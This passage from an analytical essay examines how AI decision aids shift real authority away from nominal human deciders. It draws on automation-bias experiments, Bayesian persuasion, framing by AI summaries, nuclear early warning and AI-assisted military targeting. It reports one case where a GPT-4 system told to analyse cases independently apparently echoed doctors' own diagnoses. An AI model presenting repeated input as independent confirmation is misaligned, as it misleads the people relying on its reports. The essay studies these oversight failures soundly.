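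The model also predicts how much an officer will check. Suppose the officer's favourite site is worth 100 and the software's recommended site is worth 80 to the officer on average. An uninformed officer can then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72, so becoming informed adds only 28. Without the software it would add 100. If the software were always informed and its recommended site were worth 95, studying the files would add just 5. In general, the gain from being informed is (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *B* is the value of the principal's favourite project and *α* is the fraction of that value she gets on average from the agent's favourite. As the software improves, the officer gains less from investigating, so *E* falls. The software's real authority therefore grows both because the software is better and because the officer checks less. An officer who barely checks an excellent system's recommendations may be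 using the three minutes well.

All this holds only if the software's objective is close enough to the officer's that approving an unexamined proposal is better for the officer, on average, than refusing it. If a supplier has written a scoring formula that saves money by choosing sites the army can hardly use, an uninformed officer should refuse every proposal.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed agent admits to knowing nothing and recommends doing nothing, but the officer's software always marks a site. Suppose it marks a site blindly in ten of 100 cases. With the numbers above, approving everything still does more good than harm if a blind choice does less than 720 of damage on average, which is nine times what a good recommendation is worth. The damage may stay below that level for field hospitals, but an air strike on the wrong building could easily do more harm than nine successful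 strikes do good.

### Telling automation bias from sensible trust

Automation bias means deferring to a system more than the evidence warrants. A sensible person who trusts a good system will sometimes follow wrong advice, so doing so is not enough to show bias. Researchers need to show that the person could easily have spotted the error, or would have done better by relying on the system less. It also helps to know the person's answer before they saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the user was right at first, received wrong advice and switched to it. If the user's first answer already matched the advice, researchers can't tell whether the user relied on it.

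Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and reported the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then heard what an AI system or a human analyst thought, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong. They tested for bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

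The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include the rounds in which the advice was right, which were about half of the rounds with advice. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

Some of the civilians' switching may have been sensible, since people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. But the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill did not fully explain it. The cadets also responded more to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told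 testing was still under way. The civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably a poor measure of distrust, because it seems to include the many rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

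Professionals make such mistakes in their own field too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measurement on tissue images was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they abandoned their first judgement to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one. As with the cadets, the rate must be higher among the cases where the advice was wrong.

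Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong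 AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made them much more accurate.

The largest effects come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. At these rates, the most experienced radiologists would rate about 71% of the last 40 images correctly, barely more than the 70% they would get by copying every suggestion. Their experience helped them catch wrong suggestions, but they also rejected some correct ones.

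Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that doctors wrote in real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and could not reliably tell them apart. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but such a comparison is unlikely to reveal an occasional copied mistake.

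Real systems may also be harder to supervise than experimental ones because they fail less often. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. A doctor whose system errs in every second case has a reason to keep checking. If it errs in only one case in 200, the doctor will encounter far fewer errors but may catch a smaller share of them.

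### Should people follow the better system?

One objection is that worry about deference is misplaced if the software is better than the person, and this objection has become much stronger. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302 cases. With a gap that large, a doctor who overrules the system will usually make things worse.

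Experiments on human and AI performance largely support the objection. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and combine their results, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same team's 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

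The results behind these averages vary greatly between tasks, and the comparison with AI alone is based on only 171 effect sizes. Peer-reviewed experiments also lag behind the technology. As models improve, AI outperforms people on more tasks, and on such tasks human involvement has tended to lower the score.

Overriding a system's advice can reduce accuracy even when some of the overrides correct errors. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in ten. If four of the overrides correct an error and six replace a right answer with a wrong one, the number of correct answers falls to 88. To improve on the system, the doctor has to correct more errors than they introduce. That requires distinguishing the system's ten mistakes from its 90 correct answers, which takes more than general medical skill.

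People can also misuse sound advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when a person and an AI system rely partly on the same evidence and the person treats the two opinions as independent. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient is ill, reads a test result and arrives at 70%. The system reads the same test and also says 70%. This tells the doctor nothing new, but a doctor who treats it as independent evidence will raise the estimate to about 84%. If the doctor's threshold for operating is 80%, the doctor will now operate because the same test was counted twice.

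In this model, advice helps if the new information in it outweighs the distortion it causes. If the human's and the AI's evidence overlap only a little, even a weak system helps. With more overlap, a weak system makes people's decisions worse, and it is better to withhold the advice until the system improves. With a great deal of overlap, the assisted human is never the best choice, and the decision should pass straight from the human alone to the AI alone. If AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually does best in every case.

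The objection is mostly right about results, at least where everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. But as in the wildfire game, better results do not mean that the human made the whole decision. Someone who follows a system because it performs better has given it real authority, and may have been wise to do so.

The argument also applies only to the question on which the system has proved better. Excelling at diagnosis doesn't show that a system can predict whether an 85-year-old patient would want the operation. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they can't say whether the division caused the improvement. In the officer's case, the software could estimate travel times and flood risk for each site, and the officer could decide how much risk to accept for 40 more beds. The officer would have a smaller decision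 to make, but the software's greater accuracy would be no reason to defer to it on that decision.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Many designers would have the officer choose a site before the mark appears. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research with human users that suggests deciding first reduces over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both lay people and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The effect was especially strong among doctors when an explanation came first. The cadets and pathologists had committed to an answer beforehand, which may be why they followed bad advice fairly rarely.

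Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and an hour to work on up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. In both groups, the system could also compare the doctor's view with its own.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
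|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap much below ten points. But doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference. This fits the earlier argument about following the better system. When the AI alone scores 87%, anything that makes doctors defer more is likely to raise their scores, though it would hurt them on cases like those with the planted errors. Judging first protects people against a bad system but makes them less accurate when the system is good.

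Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who judged the case before seeing the AI's advice also took longer, at 723 seconds per case compared with 631 for those who saw the advice first.

When people judge first, the organisation gains a record of what they think without the software. The 75% in the table comes from the initial answers of the doctors who judged before seeing the AI's advice. Because these answers were on record, the researchers could see that the advice had improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The same count isn't possible for the group that saw the AI's advice first.

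The trial also exposed a subtle flaw. The doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to disregard them and analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. The AI was therefore probably repeating some of the doctor's diagnoses instead of reaching them independently. A doctor who takes this agreement for independent confirmation makes the same mistake as the one who counted a single test twice. Designers can prevent the repetition by having the system record its answer before it receives the doctor's. Even then, the doctor can still double count evidence, because both may have read the same test.

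Asking the officer for a first judgement in every case would probably fail. An officer who has three minutes and knows a recommendation is coming can click on any site to make it appear. Hiding the mark in one case out of ten, chosen at random, and allowing half an hour for those cases would be more realistic. The officer would then have to compare the five sites on their merits, and the army would learn how often the officer's own choice differs from the software's. In the other nine cases, the officer would still see the mark first.

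## Filtering and framing the evidence

An army worried about deference could remove the mark, the ranking and the confidence figure, and show the officer five sites in random order with a short summary of each. The software would then recommend nothing, but it could still determine the choice through filtering (choosing which evidence reaches the nominal decider) or framing (choosing how to describe the same facts).

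Suppose one of the five sites is on a river bank. The software uses satellite images and a flood map but not reports from local drivers, one of whom has noticed a crack in the only bridge. It classifies the access track as a road, although lorries can use it only in dry weather. It estimates an 8% chance of flooding this month, but the screen shows flood warnings only at 10% or above. It cuts a 20-page file to five lines and leaves out an engineer's doubts about the soil. The last line is "dry in 11 of the past 12 years", which is true. The officer reads all five lines carefully and picks the site, but would have rejected it after reading the whole file and talking to the driver.

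The officer could easily have undone the wording by turning "dry in 11 of 12 years" into "flooded in one of 12". The other losses are harder to repair. An officer who knows about the 10% threshold can infer that the flood risk is below it, but can't tell whether it is 8% or 0.1%. With enough time, the officer could find the engineer's doubts in the full file, but the file doesn't mention the cracked bridge.

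### A rational judge and a partisan test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far someone can steer a fully rational person just by choosing what evidence she gets. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is above 50%. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

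With no evidence, the judge acquits all of 100 defendants. With a perfect test, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor does best with a test that always flags the guilty and flags the innocent with probability 3/7. It flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged defendant is guilty is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60 and acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. No test could get the prosecutor more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

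Without any evidence, the judge would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the test, she is right about 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, which is also 70. The test changed 60 verdicts without making her more accurate. She had formal authority and correctly weighed all the evidence she had, yet whoever designed the test largely determined how many people she convicted.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a bare recommendation can replace any such body of evidence. If a report replaces every result that would lead the judge to convict with the word "convict", and every result that would lead her to acquit with "acquit", she will follow these recommendations and reach the same verdict in every case, because each result behind them would have led her to that verdict. A system that only presents evidence can therefore have just as much influence as one that recommends, which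 matters for laws such as Colorado's that exclude some tools that only summarise.

### Distortion without intent

The prosecutor avoids the perfect test because he wants something different from the judge. A supplier with a commercial interest may resemble him, but a lot of software distorts evidence without anyone intending it. In those cases, nobody has tuned the errors to the judge's threshold, so they may push her either way or make no difference.

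Accidental distortion can still do more harm than the prosecutor does, because the judge may not know about it. Suppose the test flags five in seven innocent defendants, but she believes it flags one in seven. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 80, of whom 30 are guilty. If she knew the true error rate, she would put a flagged defendant's chance of guilt at 37.5%, acquit everyone and be right 70 times. Instead she puts it at 75%, convicts all 80 and is right only 50 times. Over the 100 cases she might notice that the test flags 80 people rather than the 40 she expected, but she would have no such clue in a single case.

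*Soft Deception by Design*, a set of slides on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries were more positive than the reviews, especially for low-rated hotels and those with few reviews. Because low-rated hotels benefit more, good and bad hotels become harder to tell apart. If the bias were the same for every hotel, readers who knew about it could correct for it.

### The limit on what a choice can reflect

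Information theory puts a ceiling on what a careful human can recover from a system's output. Let *S* be the situation, *O* the output and *C* the human's choice. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*C*) measures, in bits, how much knowing the choice reduces uncertainty about the situation. We can split the information that *O* and *C* together carry about *S* in two ways:

*I*(*S*;*O*) + *I*(*S*;*C*|*O*) = *I*(*S*;*C*) + *I*(*S*;*O*|*C*).

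The bar means "given that we already know". If everything the human knows about the situation comes through the system, then anyone who has seen the output learns nothing more about the situation from the choice. The human's values or mood may affect the choice, but they aren't evidence about *S*. So *I*(*S*;*C*|*O*) is zero, and since mutual information is never negative,

*I*(*S*;*C*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*O*).

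The human's choice can't carry more information about the situation than the system's output does. This result is called the data processing inequality.

In the prosecutor example, the judge starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a defendant is guilty. The test removes all of it in 40% of cases and leaves her with even odds, or one bit, in the other 60%. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 bits, so the test provides about 0.28 bits of information about guilt. Her verdicts can't contain more than that, however long she deliberates.

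The human still has a role despite the limit. The judge decides how sure she must be before convicting. Expertise also helps people get closer to the limit, because they often fail to use all the information in an output. But the officer can't work out from general expertise about bridges that this particular bridge has a crack.

Only another source can add to the information that the summary *O* provides about *S*. With a second source *T*, the total is *I*(*S*;*O*) + *I*(*S*;*T*|*O*). The second term is zero if *T* is derived entirely from *O*, as when another AI model reads the same summary. A second model that reads the full file can recover the engineer's doubts, but only someone who has been to the river can report the crack.

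Even a weak independent source can help a lot. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the judge would gain from a small amount of extra information after a flag, because the prosecutor has left her exactly at her threshold for convicting. Suppose the judge finds a witness who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the test's. Among the 60 flagged defendants, the witness implicates 21 who are guilty and nine who are innocent. The judge now convicts 30 people instead of 60, and gets 82 verdicts right instead of 70. A prosecutor who expected her to consult the witness would design a different test, so the judge might not keep the whole gain.

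### The same facts in other words

Framing can change a choice without removing any information. In a classic experiment, published in 1981 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of them chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, although the programmes were the same. Some critics reply that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the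 two descriptions differ slightly.

Language models choose new words whenever they summarise, so they can change the frame without being asked. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in about 22% of cases. One reviewer called a tablet fun, light and sometimes very fast, but returned it because it had too little storage. The summary kept the complaints but little of the praise, and the label went from neutral to negative.

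Attempts to fix one distortion often made another worse. In one test, 14.5% of review summaries changed the tone of the review. Discouraging negative words reduced that share only to 13.6%, and raised the share that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%.

The research group later tested the effect on 70 people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the original reviews. But the researchers had picked examples with extreme changes of tone, and most of the models were small or old, so a typical summary from a current model probably influences readers far less.

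*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found more modest effects in a larger experiment. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The attitudes of people who saw a summary were about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its position than those of people who saw none. A shift of that size would raise support for something from 50% to about 60%. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but the effects of benefit summaries on these were too small to distinguish from chance.

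People don't always notice this influence. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated Amazon products on a five-point scale as they read a description, an AI summary and some customer reviews. The researchers edited real summaries to make a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product, both covering the same features. A summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points if people read it before the reviews and about 0.4 if they read it afterwards. The reviews had much the same influence in either order. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Knowing about AI may offer some protection, but *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found only a weak link between such knowledge and being influenced less.

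Missing facts may matter more than tone in medicine. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 36 medical students advised on cases. Some cases were ordinary written descriptions. For others, one copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and questioned a second copy, which played the patient and answered only what the doctor asked. GPT-4 then summarized the patient's answers. The students recommended self-care at home over 30% more with these summaries than with the original descriptions, and tests or other medical resources 20% less.

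The researchers suspect that the AI-written versions hid or omitted relevant details. Much of the loss probably came from the conversation, because anything the simulated doctor didn't ask about could not reach the summary. The study can't show which advice was better for the patients. When language models judged the same cases, their average recommendations hardly changed, so a hospital that tests its summaries only on AI readers could miss a large effect on its doctors.

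### Early warning in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that monitored the Oko early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

The alert came with the system's highest reliability rating, so Petrov had to find reasons for doubt elsewhere. As Getto (2026) emphasises in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Petrov knew that the system was new and untested. He also thought that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either, but it could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, so the lack of confirmation meant little in the first minutes. Getto writes that Petrov did not report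 the alert to his superiors, whereas Petrov said in later interviews that he telephoned them and reported a malfunction.

The radar was an independent source of evidence about what was happening that night. Petrov's knowledge of nuclear strategy and of the system's short track record helped him judge how far to trust the alert, though it gave him no new evidence about what was in the sky. An officer without that knowledge might well have believed the same alert.

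An AI system could have combined the satellite and radar data into a single probability of attack within seconds. It might have shown a low figure and spared Petrov the alarm. If the probability had been correct, he would not have needed to know how the sources disagreed. But it would have been correct only if the designers had judged each source's reliability correctly.

For example, suppose the odds of an attack before the alert are 1 to 1,000. The designers believe that a satellite alert is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times, and that a silent radar is 20 times as likely if there is no attack. The combined odds are 10,000 ÷ 20 ÷ 1,000, or 1 to 2, so the screen shows 33%. Petrov distrusts the new satellites and thinks that an alert is only 100 times as likely during an attack. His odds are 100 ÷ 20 ÷ 1,000, or 1 to 200, which is about 0.5%. He can work this out if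 the screen shows the satellite and radar results separately, but if it shows only the 33%, he can't remove the excess weight given to the satellite alert.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an American incident in November 1979, when someone accidentally loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer. A realistic tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system that combined those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Combining more sensors would not have helped, because the apparent sources all came from the tape and would have agreed. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to spot the mistake.

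The article also describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain that starts with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. This would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. But the leader would have no other information, so the information limit would apply in full.

Leaders may also have fewer independent sources than they think. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, warns that AI in intelligence and conventional weapons systems can shape how leaders understand a nuclear crisis without their knowing it. For instance, two intelligence reports might agree because both analysts relied on the same model. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The two reports still wouldn't be independent, but leaders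 could take that into account when weighing them.

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) recommends that decision-makers always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, and suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. The other algorithms could catch an error that one had learned in training. But if they had all read the same sensor feed, they would probably all have accepted the 1979 tape.

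### When filtering reduces error

Nobody can examine all the evidence, so some filtering is unavoidable. Even Petrov saw a processed alert instead of raw satellite data. Higgins points out that American leaders might have less than 20 minutes to respond to a launch, and that software that sorts the data quickly could leave them more of that time to think. Similarly, an officer with three minutes won't get through the 20-page river-bank file, and a good five-line summary will tell them more than whichever page they happen to open.

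This kind of filtering doesn't lower the information limit, because it removes only material that is irrelevant to the question, and a shorter text may help people get closer to that limit. *DistillNote* (2025) tested how well clinical notes predicted heart failure before and after language models summarised them. The summaries were 36% to 79% shorter, but predictive performance fell by only 1.2% to 4.0%. This is encouraging, but the test measured a model's predictions rather than decisions by doctors, who may react differently to a summary. It also covered only one question, and a summary that keeps nearly everything relevant to heart failure may omit the patient's fear of surgery.

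Human summaries also leave things out, and AI summaries can be about as good. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated summaries by Anthropic's Sonnet model 9.12 for correctness on average, compared with 9.14 for summaries by experts. Sonnet scored lower on completeness (8.40 against 8.86) and usefulness (7.34 against 8.14), but these differences could be due to chance. Two other models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, did significantly worse than the experts on several measures.

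Designers can also filter out the AI's mistakes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld inaccurate predictions from clinicians and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition the patient has. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed conditions are.

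The case for filtering is therefore strong, as long as the reader keeps some other route to the evidence. In the product experiment, people who had read the reviews first were much less influenced by the summary. An officer could likewise open one original file before reading the five summaries, though this would take up much of the three minutes. A short call to a driver who crossed the bridge that morning might be more useful, since the driver may know something that isn't in any of the files.

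## Time, volume and the cost of disagreeing

A call to the driver might take two of the officer's three minutes. If the bridge is sound, the officer has gained nothing and the next case is waiting. If it isn't, they have to refuse the site, explain why, and perhaps answer for the delay. The officer can always refuse a site, but might never do so if checking takes longer than three minutes or if refusing causes them more trouble than approving.

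In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack, software has rated a man as a probable enemy fighter, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The evidence includes machine-translated social media posts that the analyst has no time to verify. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the rating. Rejecting it would require a reason, and the analyst doesn't have time to find one.

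### How long a reviewer has

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. At 1,000 targets, that is an average of one every 86.4 seconds. People may have spent much longer on each target, because teams can work in parallel. Ten teams working around the clock would have 14.4 minutes per target, and a hundred teams would have 2.4 hours. A single commander who approved every target personally would have an average of 86.4 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours.

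Work done beforehand affects review time as much as the number of reviewers does. If staff examined 800 of the 1,000 targets in the preceding weeks, ten teams have 72 minutes for each of the 200 new ones. Inferring review time from the number of strikes therefore requires knowing how many people reviewed the targets and what they had already done.

US military staff probably did much of the targeting work for the Iran strikes in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of fixed targets compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers normally recheck the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This preparation saves time only while it stays accurate. If a building has become a school since an analyst last examined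 it, the earlier work makes the file look more reliable than it is.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some cases than on others. An officer who gets a case every three minutes sees 160 in an eight-hour shift. Suppose a glance takes one minute and a thorough check takes another 20. Glancing at every case leaves 320 minutes, enough for 16 thorough checks, or one case in ten. If the caseload doubles to 320 cases, the officer has time for only eight thorough checks, or one case in 40. At 480 cases, glancing takes the whole shift.

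If an officer needs a thorough check to justify refusing a recommendation, and has time to check only 16 of 160 cases thoroughly, they can refuse at most 16. The approval rate then can't fall below 90%, even if a third of the recommendations are bad.

### What an override costs the reviewer

A reviewer with enough time may still approve a recommendation they doubt. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a chance *p* that the system is wrong. Overriding a sound recommendation costs the reviewer *K*₁, in blame, extra work or lost promotion, and approving a bad one costs *K*₂. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − *p*)*K*₁, and the expected cost of approving is *pK*₂. Overriding is therefore cheaper for the reviewer only if

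*p* > *K*₁ / (*K*₁ + *K*₂).

If the reviewer's penalty is 9 for wrongly overriding the system and 1 for wrongly approving its advice, they will override only when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 90%. A reviewer who sees a 30% chance that a target is really a school will approve the strike, because the average penalty is 0.3 for approving and 6.3 for overriding. But if a wrong strike does 99 times as much harm as a wrongly cancelled one, the army should want the reviewer to cancel at any risk above 1%. A reviewer who has no automation bias and judges the system's reliability accurately may still approve.

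*K*₁ is often larger than *K*₂ because the log records who overrode the recommendation, and a superior can ask why. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation shares the blame with the software, and only if someone discovers the mistake. *K*₂ is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery, so a penalty of 20 that follows one wrong approval in 20 gives a *K*₂ of only 1. For the hiring manager with the red, amber and green labels, *K*₂ is close to zero when the label is red, because colleagues won't notice that a rejected candidate was good. They will notice if the manager overrides a red label and the candidate then does badly.

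Some overrides burden the reviewer even when the override is right, for example by requiring a written justification or a call to an impatient superior. If this burden is *k*, the threshold rises to (*K*₁ + *k*) / (*K*₁ + *K*₂). Once *k* is as large as *K*₂, the threshold reaches 100%, and the reviewer gains nothing by overriding even a recommendation they know to be wrong.

Time and incentives also interact. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases. Before looking at a case, the reviewer puts *p*, the probability that the system is wrong, at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning sign multiplies those odds by its strength, which is how many times more likely the sign is to appear when the system is wrong than when it is right.

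| Cost of wrongly overriding | Cost of wrongly approving | Chance of error needed to override | Strength of warning sign needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 171 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | About 2 |

Few signs that a reviewer could spot in three minutes are 171 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right. In the last row, a fairly weak sign is enough to justify disagreeing. But a reviewer who has no time to find any sign still puts the chance of an error at 5% and approves everything, whichever row applies.

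The model leaves out conscience, which for most people would make approving a strike on a school far worse than a reprimand. That should make the threshold much lower for reviewers who suspect something, but it doesn't help those who have had no time to become suspicious. A high threshold can also be right. A ship's crew should need strong evidence before overriding software that warns of an incoming missile, because ignoring a real missile may sink the ship, while a false alarm wastes a manoeuvre.

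### Maven and the size of the staff

The American software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. According to Albergotti, Maven can suggest targets and help staff decide which to hit first and with what weapons.

The best-known figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her paper *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reported that a US Army corps using Maven had roughly matched the output of a targeting operation from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

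The comparison draws on the corps's experience in exercises, so it doesn't show how many people reviewed targets in Iran. Cutting the staff from 2,000 to 20 also doesn't necessarily reduce the judgement applied to targets by the same proportion. If 100 of the 2,000 assessed targets and the rest moved data between systems, replacing them all with 20 full-time assessors cuts the number of assessors to a fifth. If only ten assessed targets, the number doubles. In both cases, though, far fewer people handle each file and might notice something odd about it.

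### Lavender and the 20-second review

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, describe a much shorter review, but they rely on anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found about 10% of its identifications wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm the person was a man.

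The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. The military could have had that rule even if officers spent 20 seconds on each name. But the two accounts of what the software does contradict each other, and outsiders can't determine which is right.

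If the officers' account is accurate, the review could hardly have caught the errors that mattered, because confirming that someone is a man doesn't distinguish a militant from a male civilian. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. The number of names alone didn't require such a fast review. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A large army could probably find 50 analysts, or 200 if it wanted the work done in eight days.

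### The school in Minab

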